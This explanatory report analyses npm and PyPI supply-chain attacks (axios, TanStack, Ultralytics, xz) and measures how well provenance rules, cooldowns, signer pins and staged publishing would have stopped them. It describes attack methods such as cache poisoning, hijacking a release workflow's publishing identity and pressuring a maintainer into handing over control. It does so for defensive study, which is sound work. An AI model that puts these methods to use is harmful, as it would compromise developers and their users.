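The first infection Huntress recorded came 89 seconds after the release of 1.14.1. Many projects accept any newer 1.x version automatically, so a build or a developer's computer could install it without anyone choosing to. Version 1.14.1 stayed on the registry for about two hours and 53 minutes, and 0.30.4 for about two hours and 15 minutes. In that time, at least 135 computers that Huntress monitored contacted the attacker's server.

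No human could have responded quickly enough to prevent that first infection, and even Socket's scan of the dependency had taken more than four times as long. As with Cline, the provenance anomaly was available in time, but it could protect a user only if the program installing axios compared the registry entries and refused the release. npm did not do this, so the anomaly, though public, did not protect the people installing axios that night.

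According to Adventures in Nodeland, a workflow OpenAI used in signing its macOS applications downloaded a malicious version, and OpenAI had to replace the signing certificates for several products, including ChatGPT's desktop application. The company traced the exposure partly to the lack of a minimum age for new packages. A one-day cooldown would have kept out both versions, including the one with nothing unusual in its provenance. But a cooldown doesn't detect anything itself, and it would have worked here because other people's scanners and infected computers exposed the attack within three hours.

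Axios later added instructions for verifying its provenance with npm's signature-checking command. That command checks only the attestations a package has, and 1.14.1 had none, so the attestation check could not have failed. The project also turned off install scripts in its own development setup, a setting that would have stopped setup.js from running.

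## How often a provenance rule catches attacks and blocks honest releases

In both the Cline and axios attacks, a manual upload stood out because earlier releases had come from a trusted publisher. Two attacks are too few to show how common that is, or how often honest maintainers break their own pattern. The package manager pnpm has an optional rule against weaker provenance, which Kochan's *pnpm 10.21* introduced as no-downgrade. Better evidence comes from Santos-Grueiro, who found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the rule on, and measured how many attacks it would have caught and how many ordinary installations it breaks.

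### The rule as an algorithm

In pnpm 10, the version behind most of the study's figures, every release *v* has a rank *r(v)*:

- 2 if a trusted publisher uploaded it
- 1 if it has a provenance attestation but no trusted publisher
- 0 if it has neither

When pnpm considers installing *v*, it takes these steps:

1. Collect every version of the package that came out before *v*, whatever its version number. If *v* is an ordinary release, leave out test versions.
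2. Find the highest rank among them.
3. Refuse *v* if *r(v)* is lower than that.

If the check refuses one release, the whole installation stops with an error. According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, the check uses only publication dates. This prevents an attacker from placing a release earlier in the history, because the publisher chooses the version number but the registry records the time.

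In April 2026, for example, the developers of uuid, a library that generates unique identifiers, fixed a flaw that let some of its functions write outside the memory buffer they were given. OSV's *CVE-2026-41907* (2026) rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. Version 14.0.0 already had the fix. Ten days later the project backported it, applying the same fix to older release lines for people who had not moved to version 14.

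| Version | Published | Route | Rank | Highest earlier rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0 | 19 April | Trusted publisher | 2 | At most 2 | Accepted |
| 13.0.1 | 29 April | By hand | 0 | 2 | Refused |
| 12.0.1 | 29 April | Trusted publisher | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| 11.1.1 | 29 April | Trusted publisher | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| 13.0.2 | 4 May | Trusted publisher | 2 | 2 | Accepted |

The same fix arrived on two other release lines minutes later, which strongly suggested that 13.0.1 was genuine, but the rule does not use that kind of context. For five days, a project on the 13.x line that enforced the rule had to keep the flaw, make an exception or move to version 14.

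### What the rule costs

On 27 September 2026, Santos-Grueiro turned the rule on and tried to install the latest versions of two sets of npm packages with pnpm 10.29.3. Among the 1,000 most downloaded packages, 16 failed to install (1.6%). Among 997 packages drawn at random from the most recently updated, 76 failed (7.6%). In a second random draw a week later, 9.2% failed.

In 83 of these 92 failures, pnpm blocked a dependency rather than the package itself. All 92 trace to only 34 releases. The study doesn't establish that a maintainer authorised each release, but npm still served them all, and it normally removes known malware.

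One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages and 15 of the other 76. Semver is a library for comparing version numbers, with about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let a crafted input tie up a program, and published the fix as 7.5.2, with provenance. In July one of them backported it to the 6.x line by hand. Nobody has published a 6.x version since, so any package that needs that line gets 6.3.1, and pnpm reports a possible takeover. Because one release caused so many of the failures, the 1.6% figure is not very stable, and its 95% interval is 0.0% to 4.5%.

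A lapse in provenance can also keep causing refusals long after it happens. The package undici-types dropped provenance with version 6.19.3 in July 2024, and pnpm refuses that version and every later one before 7.1.0, when provenance returned. Such lapses are not rare. Of the 188 packages in the study's samples that had ever attached provenance or an attestation to an ordinary release, 19 later published one without it.

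The rule blocks a much smaller share of releases than of installations, because one installation can pull in many packages and fails if the rule refuses any of them. In the study's samples, the rule refused 83 of 18,225 ordinary npm releases, or about 0.46%, and 66 of the refused releases came from a single package. However, the samples favour packages that publish often, and most of the sampled packages had never published provenance, so they could not trigger the rule.

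Users respond to the refusals by making exceptions. Among the repositories that enable the rule, 994 exempt semver 6.3.1 by its exact version, which leaves the rest of the package protected, but 290 exempt whole packages. Another package manager, aube, turns the rule on by default and had to build in exceptions for 12 packages. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists innocent causes of a refusal, including manual backports, company registry mirrors that strip out the provenance fields, and release shortcuts that skip the usual job. One of the 12 packages is eslint-config-prettier, which an attacker took over in 2025. pnpm's rule would have flagged all four malicious versions, but a repeat of that attack would pass aube's check.

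### What the rule catches

Registries delete malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct their records from advisories and post-mortems. The study covers 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI. In these incidents, attackers used stolen tokens or accounts to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule, adapted to attestations for the PyPI cases, flags 17 of the 41 releases, which come from 5 of the 12 incidents.

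Those were the only five in which the package had published provenance or attestations before the attack, so in the other seven there was no earlier evidence to compare the release with. Thirteen of the 24 missed releases came out before npm supported provenance, so no rule of this kind could have flagged them. The remaining 11 are from 2025 and 2026 and include the compromised versions of chalk and debug, two very popular packages.

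Much of the rule's success comes from comparing each release with the best earlier one. A variant that compares each release only with the one before it flags just 5 of the 41, because an attacker's second upload matches the first. In the 2025 attack on the build tool nx, for example, this variant flags one of eight malicious releases.

These results probably overstate how well the rule works. The reconstruction assumes that malicious releases had no provenance, which is inferred from other facts for two of the five flagged incidents. The attackers also had little reason to evade a check that hardly anyone ran. With the access they had, they could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past pnpm by adding evidence. For most of these, they could have attached provenance from their own repository, because the rule checks whether provenance exists, not which repository it names.

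The 12 incidents are also all compromises outside the pipeline, because the study excludes other kinds. Its wider data include some attacks from inside the pipeline, in which attackers published 119 malicious versions of 46 packages through the project's own trusted publisher, as happened with the TanStack releases of May 2026. The rule flags none of these versions.

The wider data, a census of every npm malware advisory from April 2023 to September 2026, cover 1,654 established packages that attackers compromised. Only 289 of them (17.5%) had a trusted publisher or provenance on any earlier release, so the rule had no baseline for the other 82.5%. The 17.5% is very uncertain because a few campaigns hit hundreds of packages at once, and packages from the same campaign tend to be similar. The share with earlier evidence ranged from 0.8% to 97.7% across the five largest campaigns. Two campaigns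 supply about half of the 289 packages, and the share falls to 9.3% without them. Resampling whole incidents instead of single packages gives an interval of 6.5% to 43.9%.

The rule flags at most 507 of the census's 4,229 malicious versions, or 12%. That averages about one every two and a half days, though they came in bursts. GitHub reports that over 30,000 packages are published on npm each day. If the false alarm rate in the study's samples held for all of npm, the rule would flag around 140 honest releases a day, or about 30 without the one package that dominates the count. There might therefore be roughly 70 to 340 false alarms for each malicious version flagged. This is a rough estimate from an unrepresentative sample, but even the lower figure would have to be about 70 times too high before most alerts were attacks.

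A ratio like that is bad for a rule that blocks installations automatically. It is much more tolerable for a rule that flags releases for people to review, since a small team could review a hundred or so a day. GitHub describes the signal as a prompt for this kind of review. When a package stops using trusted publishing, people in the community investigate whether an attacker published the new release.

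### Why backports and thefts look alike

Manual backports cause many of the refusals, so one remedy is to compare a release only with earlier releases on its own release line. Users asked pnpm's developers for this change, and Santos-Grueiro tested it. It allows uuid 13.0.1 and semver 6.3.1, and might prevent up to 59 of the 92 failed installations.

It also lets through 3 of the 17 malicious releases that pnpm's rule flags. One is axios 0.30.4, and the other two are versions of eslint-config-prettier, also on older lines. A maintainer who backports a fix by hand and an attacker who uploads malware to the same line can leave the same provenance, so no threshold based on provenance can separate the two releases. One of pnpm's maintainers had rejected the request because an attacker with a stolen token can publish on any line. Attackers could choose a line they knew had no provenance, or start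 a new line with no history, although fewer projects would install a new major version automatically.

Release age is more helpful. pnpm can skip the check for releases older than a chosen cutoff, on the assumption that somebody would have noticed malware by then. Every release that blocked a popular package was at least 629 days old, so a one-year cutoff removes all 16 failures. A 30-day cutoff leaves 19 failures among the recently updated packages, down from 77 on the same day. Of the 17 flagged malicious releases, 16 were gone from the registry within 30 days, and the other's removal date is unknown. In the census, however, 22% of flagged versions still had no advisory after 30 days. The cutoff also doesn't help with fresh backports, so pnpm would still have refused uuid 13.0.1 on the day its users needed it.

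Making the ranking more detailed can add refusals. Later versions of pnpm rank staged publishing, which requires human approval, above an ordinary trusted publisher. In a rerun with one of these versions, five of the recently updated packages that had failed before now installed, but seven others newly failed. Five of those seven failed because a project had staged one release but not a later one. A maintainer who tries the safer method once therefore has to keep using it, or people who use the rule won't be able to install new versions.

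### Pinning the signer's identity

The no-downgrade rule does not check who signed a release. A stricter method pins the signer by recording the identity in one release's certificate and raising an alert when a later release has a different identity. This would expose an attacker who attaches provenance from their own repository.

Santos-Grueiro tested pins on 165 packages with at least two releases signed through Sigstore, mostly from npm and PyPI. A pin on the full identity raised an alert for 125 (75.8%) of them, because the identity includes the branch or tag from which the workflow ran. Many projects create a new tag for every version, such as v3.1.0 and then v3.1.1, so every release has a new identity even though nothing about the project has changed. About three quarters of the PyPI packages sign only from tags, compared with 18% of the npm packages.

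If the rule doesn't check the branch or tag, the share of packages with an alert drops to 13.9%. Some of those alerts come from projects that moved or renamed a repository or started using a new workflow file. Checking only the repository lowers the share to 7.9%, but the rule would then accept a release from any workflow in that repository.

The branch name can be worth checking. Of 23 packages that sign from several branches, 15 use branches named after a release line, so the name shows which line a workflow was meant to publish. Santos-Grueiro suggests pinning the repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch for projects that maintain release lines on separate branches. GitHub's own verification command leaves out both branch and tag by default, so the 75.8% is a reason to avoid a tempting, stricter rule, not a measurement of what users now experience.

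Signer pins flagged none of the 41 reconstructed attacks, because the malicious releases had no signatures and a pin compares two values only when both exist. A pin on the account name that accepted any account the package had used before also flagged none, because the attackers published from maintainers' own accounts. A signer pin is therefore useful mainly alongside a rule against missing evidence. If pnpm also checked the repository, attackers could no longer pass its check with provenance from a different repository.

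Pinning has also caused problems on the web. Browsers once let a site pin its encryption keys, but a site that changed its keys could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome eventually removed the feature.

### Letting a project declare its pipelines

All of these rules use a project's past releases as a proxy for what it intends. The registry could instead let the project declare which repository and workflow may publish, for which release lines, and whether people may still upload by hand, then refuse any upload that doesn't match. This would handle errors better than pnpm's rule, because a maintainer who publishes a backport by hand would see the error immediately and could rerun the release through the workflow. Under pnpm's rule, the people installing the package see the error, sometimes three years later.

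Santos-Grueiro replayed two such policies, inferring from each package's history what that package would have declared. The single-pipeline policy requires every release to come from the project's registered repository. The line-by-line policy lets a project mark some release lines as manual.

| Rule | Popular installs that still fail, of 16 | Recently updated installs that still fail, of 76 | Malicious releases refused, of 17 |
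|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 16 | 76 | 17 |
| Comparison within each release line | At least 2 | At least 31 | 14 |
| Declared single pipeline | 16 | At least 70 | 17 |
| Declared line by line | At least 2 | At least 37 | 14 or 15 |

Even with declarations, a project must trade off allowing backports against preventing thefts. A project that allows manual uploads to a release line also lets thieves upload to it, as axios would have done with its 0.x line. But the project makes this choice openly and can close the line later. The single-pipeline policy would also block fewer honest releases than its failures suggest, because maintainers who knew the registry would refuse a manual backport would presumably have published it through the pipeline.

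Registries already support parts of a provenance rule. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, let maintainers block all uploads made with tokens to a package. In the reconstructed incidents, this setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 they published from a hijacked account.

Someone who controls the account can also edit the declaration, so Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries delay such edits and record them in a public log. Similarly, according to GitHub, npm has since June 2026 made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after their e-mail address changes. This restriction would probably have stopped the axios attacker, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who knows to leave the address unchanged.

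### Waiting a day instead

The malicious releases in the 12 incidents stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Santos-Grueiro calculates that a strict one-day cooldown, which needs no provenance, would have kept out 36 of the 41, compared with the 17 that the no-downgrade rule flagged. A seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40.

In this set, the provenance rule and a one-day cooldown together cover all 41 releases. The rule flags 17 of them, including all five that outlast the cooldown (four of eslint-config-prettier and one of the build tool @rspack/core). With so few incidents, this full coverage is partly luck.

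These incidents are also well-known attacks on popular packages, which people tend to notice quickly. In the census, 76% of the malicious versions had an advisory within a day, but only 45% of the versions that the no-downgrade rule flags did. Both figures understate what a one-day wait achieves, because advisories often appear after the registry has removed a release. Still, the gap between them suggests that the rule may add more to a cooldown than the 12 incidents imply.

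pnpm 11 and later wait one day by default, but the wait is strict only if the user has set its length explicitly. Otherwise, if no version old enough satisfies a request, pnpm installs a newer one.

Cooldowns have spread quickly. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, and found that 135 adopted its cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. Where the researchers could establish a motive, it was nearly always security, and the immediate trigger was often a warning from an automated checker. Most settings that gave a general delay used seven days. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default for everyone. In *The case for a cooldown*, GitHub bases this default on a review of 21 incidents and concedes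 that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

A cooldown holds back every honest release, including urgent fixes. Dependabot avoids some of these delays by proposing security updates immediately. In pnpm, users have to exempt a package or version themselves. Still, a delayed release becomes available on its own after a day, while a release that fails the no-downgrade rule stays blocked until somebody intervenes.

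### If everyone waits

A cooldown works only if somebody discovers the malware during the wait. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) objects that the discoverer is usually a victim, so people who wait are relying on others to install the release first, get hacked and raise the alarm. Paterson also argues that if everyone waited a week, the attack would start a week later.

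William Woodruff, whose 2025 essay helped popularise cooldowns, answers that the people who find malware are mostly not its victims. Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026) reports that Woodruff expects security companies to keep looking for malware because they profit from finding it first, and some users to always want the newest version. pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* makes the same argument and names four such companies.

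The axios attack gives each of them some support. Socket and Elastic found the malware by examining packages, without needing a victim, while Sophos and Huntress started from infected computers. Under a universal cooldown, scanners would still have had the whole waiting period to examine the packages, but there would have been little or no evidence from infected computers. Nobody seems to have measured what share of malicious releases are discovered only through victims, and that share determines how much protection a universal cooldown would still give. For releases that can be discovered without victims, the cooldown would be about as good as the content review done during the wait.

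npm now does some of that review itself, scanning each release before anyone can install it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but criticizes npm for publishing neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. It also questions whether a scan of about five minutes leaves enough time to run a package and observe it properly; independent scanners that have a day or a week can do more.

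Paterson would go further and have registries hold every new release for some days in an upload queue, where scanners, volunteers and anyone else could examine the changes. This would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and nobody would have to be the first victim. The registry could also notify the maintainers that a release was waiting. This would be a very good provenance check, because the maintainers know whether they made the release. In an attack like the one on axios, the notice would have to reach the other maintainers, not only the hijacked account.

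Like a cooldown, a queue delays urgent fixes, but it does so for everyone at once. Several readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that security fixes would need a way to skip the queue, which an attacker could also use. One replied that skipping could require a public vulnerability report, which would draw a lot of attention to a malicious upload.

Attackers can also respond by writing code that does nothing until the cooldown has passed. Scanners then have more time to find the code, but can no longer count on detecting it by its behavior. A missing attestation remains visible however long the attacker waits, provided that the user's settings still check for it. Santos-Grueiro found 588 repositories with both a cooldown and an age cutoff, after which pnpm skips the provenance check. In 157 of them, the cutoff was no longer than the cooldown, so by the time pnpm would install a release,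 it was already too old to be checked, unless the user had exempted that package from the cooldown.

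## The TanStack releases of May 2026: malicious code with valid provenance

The rules in the last section flag releases that lack their usual evidence, so they can catch attackers who bypass the project's pipeline but not those who get inside it. An attack on the Python library Ultralytics in December 2024 used both routes within a few days.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics is a popular computer vision library. On 4 December 2024, its release workflow published version 8.3.41 on PyPI with code that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. The project's public repository did not contain this code. The attacker had tampered with a cache that the workflow used during the build. Somebody probably exploited the same kind of weakness at Cline a year later.

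The PyPI audit log reproduced in Gooding (2024), *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, shows that version 8.3.41 stayed up for about 12 hours. Three and a half hours after its removal, the workflow published 8.3.42, which also contained a miner and stayed up for an hour. About a day and a half later, the attacker uploaded two more malicious versions, this time with an unrevoked PyPI token that probably dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing.

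| | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Route | The project's release workflow | A leftover token |
| Attestation | Valid, from the expected repository and workflow | None |
| Source commit | Recorded in the attestation | No matching activity in the repository |
| Harmful content | Cryptocurrency miner | Code that downloads and runs a miner |

A provenance check could have flagged only the second pair, and even then the project had little history for comparison, because PyPI had introduced attestations only the month before. Users exposed 8.3.41 through its content and behaviour. One noticed that the PyPI code differed from the code on GitHub, and another reported that the new version was using all of their CPU capacity.

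The attestations on the first pair still helped investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attestations ruled out a stolen token, so the harmful code had to be in the source repository or enter during the build. The repository was clean, so the code must have entered during the build.

Glenn Jocher, the chief executive of Ultralytics, announced that the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". William Woodruff of Trail of Bits objected that the attacker hadn't bypassed it. The workflow had produced valid attestations, and their signed timestamps and source references helped confirm that the attacker got in through the cache. Woodruff was right about the mechanism. Jocher seems to have expected a signature to show that the code was safe, which it can't do.

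### From a proposed change to 84 releases

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications, with 295 packages on npm. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages, 84 in total. The project used trusted publishing, and the attacker did not steal an npm token.

TanStack's postmortem describes three weaknesses that were harmful only in combination. One workflow automatically ran code from outsiders' proposed changes to measure their effect on package size. That workflow shared a cache with the release workflow. And any code running in the release workflow could obtain the short-lived identity that npm accepts for publishing.

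The attacker proposed a change, and by 11:29 its code had left altered files in the cache. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the proposal and closed it, so its public page no longer showed any changes. The altered files stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer merged an unrelated fix and the release workflow started. The workflow loaded the files, and the planted code used the workflow's identity to upload the malicious packages directly to npm.

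The author of the size-measuring workflow had tried to contain outsiders' code by giving it read-only permissions. Those permissions don't cover the cache.

The provenance of the malicious packages was accurate. It named TanStack's repository, the release workflow, the main branch and GitHub's build service. pnpm's no-downgrade rule would therefore not have blocked the packages, and a check against a pinned signer would have passed even if the pin included the branch.

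The attacker never edited the publishing workflow's file, but the attacker's code controlled what the workflow's runs published. The postmortem's statement that the attacker did not compromise the workflow itself is therefore true only of the file.

### Level 2, not level 3

Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, and several other accounts reported that the packages carried valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If these reports were correct, the strictest grade of build security had failed.

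SLSA (2026) corrects this in its analysis of the attack. The attestations were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2, which does not require the build service to isolate builds from each other. The attack broke three of level 3's isolation rules by planting false cache entries, reaching the signing identity and influencing a later build.

SLSA concludes that a level 3 build service would have prevented the attack. That is close to true by definition, because level 3 rules out the cache tampering the attack depended on. The conclusion leaves largely open how easily TanStack could have obtained such a service. On GitHub, a project reaches level 3 by running its build through a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own. The project then has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow, rather than every developer who can influence its pipeline.

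Level 3 also would not have corrected the original mistake, which was to run strangers' code with the project's privileges. That is dangerous even if the workflow's cache is isolated, because the code may steal other credentials.

### What the first observers saw

The postmortem's summary credits Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity with discovering the attack, but a later passage credits a GitHub user called carlini with opening the public report. The discussion, which traeai's *TanStack NPM Packages Compromised* reproduces, shows that Kurmi opened the report. Carlini replied that it was correct and that they had alerted npm a few minutes earlier. TanStack says the attack was detected within 20 minutes, but its own timeline puts the public report about 30 minutes after the first batch of releases and 24 minutes after the second.

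StepSecurity's scanner had reacted within minutes to one of the packages, router-generator 1.166.48. Kurmi (2026), in *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, lists what triggered it:

- heavily disguised code
- a script in an unusual place, at the top level of the package
- an install step that fetched code from a Git address
- text typical of programs that steal credentials

All of these are content signals. Carlini doesn't say what first drew their attention, but the signs they told others to look for were also in the content. Each package had a new optional dependency and a 2.3-megabyte file that nothing else in the package referred to. The file was missing from the package's list of files to publish.

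Kurmi's comparison of the malicious version with the last clean one shows how different the two kinds of evidence looked.

| router-generator | 1.166.42, genuine | 1.166.48, malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | GitHub Actions, as trusted publisher | The same |
| Number of files | 101 | 124 |
| Unpacked size | 0.87 MB | 3.21 MB |
| Optional dependencies | None | One |
| Disguised script at the top level | None | 2.3 MB on a single line |

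The new dependency's code came from the attacker's copy of TanStack's repository, but its address appeared to belong to the original. GitHub lets people reach commits in a copy through the original's address, so a reviewer who trusted the name in the address would have misjudged where the code came from.

The provenance became useful once carlini knew that the packages were malicious. The publisher field showed that the packages had come through the trusted publisher, so carlini inferred that the release workflow was compromised and that replacing npm tokens probably would not stop further malicious releases. Carlini also warned that the malware seemed to delete a victim's files if a stolen GitHub token stopped working. Revoking every token, the usual first response, could therefore have destroyed data without fixing the compromised workflow.

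Working out the extent of the attack took longer. StepSecurity's first notice listed five packages, and carlini's comment listed 14. At about 21:00, a scan by TanStack established that 42 were affected. TanStack could not unpublish them, because npm does not let maintainers unpublish a package that others depend on. It marked the versions as deprecated, which produces a warning but doesn't prevent installation, and asked npm to remove them. The postmortem estimates that relying on npm for removal adds hours of delay. According to OSV (2026), GitHub finished reviewing the security advisory at 00:12, almost five hours after the first release.

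The malware was also a worm that spread itself by using stolen credentials to infect other packages the victim could publish. SLSA puts its reach at more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, a company further down the supply chain, reports in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the attackers got into its GitHub environment but not into customers' production systems.

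### Failed runs that still published

Both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed. The project's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, yet new versions appeared on npm under the workflow's identity. The attestation that Kurmi reproduces links to the run. Anyone who followed the link could have seen the contradiction, but SLSA notes that standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

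SLSA recommends an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. The first run ended eight seconds after its packages reached npm, so an automatic alert could have gone out more than five minutes before the second batch. SLSA also suggests that the alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because outsiders raised the alarm within half an hour, and most of the exposure came afterwards, before the malicious versions were removed.

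Instead of only sending an alert, a registry could hold every upload until the run behind it had finished, and reject the upload if the run failed. This would have stopped all 84 versions, but it would also briefly delay everyone else's uploads. A legitimate run can publish a package and then fail at a later step, such as posting the release notes. The accounts of the attack include no estimate of how often that happens, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

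An attacker can avoid the signal by not breaking the tests. TanStack's postmortem counts the broken tests as luck. If the tests had passed, the normal publishing step would have run and produced tidier packages. TanStack thinks the malware could then have gone unnoticed for hours longer. There would also have been no failed runs to serve as a clue. But StepSecurity's scanner flagged the disguised script and the install step that came with the malware, so the packages' content might still have exposed them quickly.

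The postmortem also proposes checking which workflow step an upload came from. This check would have caught the TanStack attack even if the tests had passed, because the uploads did not come from the publishing step. It would have missed the first two compromised Ultralytics versions, because the attacker altered the package during the build and the project's normal process then published it.

### Whether valid provenance misleads people

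Nine days before the TanStack attack, the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland called provenance "worse than useless" against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's identity, because a trustworthy signature makes the malware look credible. Its example was axios, whose malicious versions had no provenance, so the objection applies much better to TanStack, where every signature was genuine.

SLSA doesn't mention the newsletter in its analysis, but it answers the same objection and concedes much of it. In SLSA's view, provenance only supplies evidence, so users also need a policy for deciding which evidence is good enough, isolated builds to make the evidence reliable, and monitoring for problems the evidence can't show.

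The policy part of this answer would have done little against the TanStack attack. SLSA acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed. It also recommends requiring records of how each source change was reviewed and merged, but those records would probably have looked normal too, since the two changes that set off the malicious runs were ordinary fixes merged by a maintainer. Isolation would have stopped the attack, and monitoring would have revealed it. SLSA also suggests checking the content itself, by attaching signed results of code scans and reviews to a release and by having independent parties rebuild the package and compare the results.

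Woodruff rejects the objection more flatly, arguing in ENOSUCHBLOG's *You shouldn't trust Trusted Publishing* that trusted publishing is a way for one machine to authenticate to another, and that people who debate whether humans can trust it are making a category error. According to an extract in LinuxBot's *Woodruff*, PyPI deliberately does not display trusted publishing as a green checkmark. npm's website does give packages with provenance a checkmark, according to Adventures in Nodeland. The newsletter's complaint about how npm presents provenance is therefore fair, but it is a weaker claim than saying provenance itself does harm.

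None of these sources has evidence that anyone installed a malicious TanStack version because of its provenance. The provenance probably influenced few people, since many projects accept new versions automatically, without anyone visiting the package's page first. The greater danger is that a reviewer or a tool skips the content check when the provenance is valid. StepSecurity's scanner checked the content anyway and caught the packages. In both attacks, the provenance later helped people work out what had gone wrong, though such help comes too late for the first victims.

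Adventures in Nodeland suggests three alternatives. npm could flag a release if the maintainer published it from an unfamiliar device, in a new login session or from a different time zone. This is also a provenance check, and it would have missed the malicious TanStack releases, which came from the same build service as the legitimate ones. The newsletter also proposes a waiting period for new releases, which would have helped here because outsiders recognised the malware quickly. The third proposal is to require a second maintainer to approve every release of a very popular package.

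### A person before each release

Attackers used the same method again after TanStack. In June, a worm called Miasma infected Red Hat's cloud services packages on npm. It published the malicious versions from Red Hat's own workflows, so they too had genuine provenance. Further attacks using the method involved the code generator OpenAPI React Query Codegen in August and GHAPPIER in September.

npm's response to an earlier worm had mostly dealt with malware that was already known. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that it removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained recognised traces of the malware. Neither step helps against the first release of something new, and neither addresses TanStack's main complaint about trusted publishing, which is that nobody reviews the individual release.

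Staged publishing adds that review. If a project's workflow can only stage releases, code that steals the workflow's identity can queue a malicious version, but a maintainer still has to approve it with a second authentication factor. Maintainers have begun to use staged publishing. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* (Best, 2026) describes how the developers of nuqs, a JavaScript library with over three million downloads a week, used it to harden their releases.

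At TanStack, a maintainer would have had to approve 42 packages at about 19:20 and the same 42 again six minutes later. The requests would not have been unexpected, because a maintainer had merged two fixes a few minutes earlier and each merge started the release workflow. An approver who checked only the package names and version numbers might have approved the first batch. Anyone who opened the run would have seen that the tests had failed, and anyone who compared the files would have found the disguised script.

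Approval works best when the attacker chooses the time of the release, because the maintainers know they did not start it. It is weaker when the attacker infects a release the maintainers planned. The approver expects that release, and its run and provenance look right, so only the content of the finished package can reveal the problem. Comparing the source code with the previous version would not be enough, because in both the Ultralytics and TanStack attacks the harmful code never reached the main source.

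A single approver may also be the person whose computer the attacker controls, as with axios. The second factor makes approval harder to fake, but Saayman had two-factor authentication too. Requiring two maintainers to approve, as Adventures in Nodeland proposes, would give better protection, though many widely used packages have only one. The newsletter acknowledges this but argues that such projects are already a risk to everyone who depends on them, and that other maintainers should step in once a package becomes popular enough.

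## The xz backdoor of 2024: a trusted maintainer as the attacker

Having a maintainer approve each release helps only if the maintainer is honest. In the xz attack, an authorized maintainer built, signed and published the malicious releases.

xz is a compression tool that Linux distributions use to pack and unpack software, and other programs can load its library, liblzma. On Debian, Fedora and some related systems, one program that did so was sshd, which lets people log in to a computer over a network. sshd has no need for compression. But these distributions had modified it to tell systemd, the service manager, when it had started, and the systemd library they used for this loaded liblzma. A backdoor in a small compression project could therefore give an attacker control of servers.

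### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), compiled by the programmer Russ Cox, begins on 29 October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. More patches followed, and Collin accepted several. In April 2022 a correspondent called Jigar Kumar began to complain on the mailing list that patches were being accepted too slowly, and in June Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. About two weeks later another correspondent, Dennis Ens, urged Collin to hand over at least part of the project. Many of the complainers' e-mail addresses appear nowhere else, even in data breaches, so Cox thinks they probably belonged to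 fake identities created to pressure Collin.

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes to xz directly. Cox dates their first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, date it to December 2022. Przymus and Durieux also found that most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and set up the project's GitHub organisation, which made Jia Tan its owner.

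After the attack, Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work commit by commit. In his notes, published by Tukaani, the project behind xz, he judged most of it sound and criticized mainly style and small bugs. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Anyone who had vetted Jia Tan's record before 2024 would have found the work of a competent volunteer.

### A genuine signature

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Collin (username Larhzu) confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both release archives, and adds in *xz backdoor* that any archive signed by Collin is Collin's own work. Fedora had added Jia Tan's public key to its xz package in May 2023. The newer archives were signed with the same key as the older ones, as Persson pointed out on a Fedora mailing list, so a check that pinned the signer would have passed.

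Persson could not tell from this whether the attacker had been preparing for a long time or had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts. In the first public disclosure, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund considered theft less likely because the same person had written to several mailing lists about supposed fixes for the backdoor's side effects. The signature would have been equally valid in either case, which is why *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses xz to illustrate the limits of checking signatures at installation.

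People later searched the project's history for other anomalies and noticed odd time zones on some commits. Collin gives mundane explanations in his notes. For example, Jia Tan made one supposedly suspicious commit and, by agreement, put it in Collin's name because Collin had written much of it.

### Data in the repository, script in the archive

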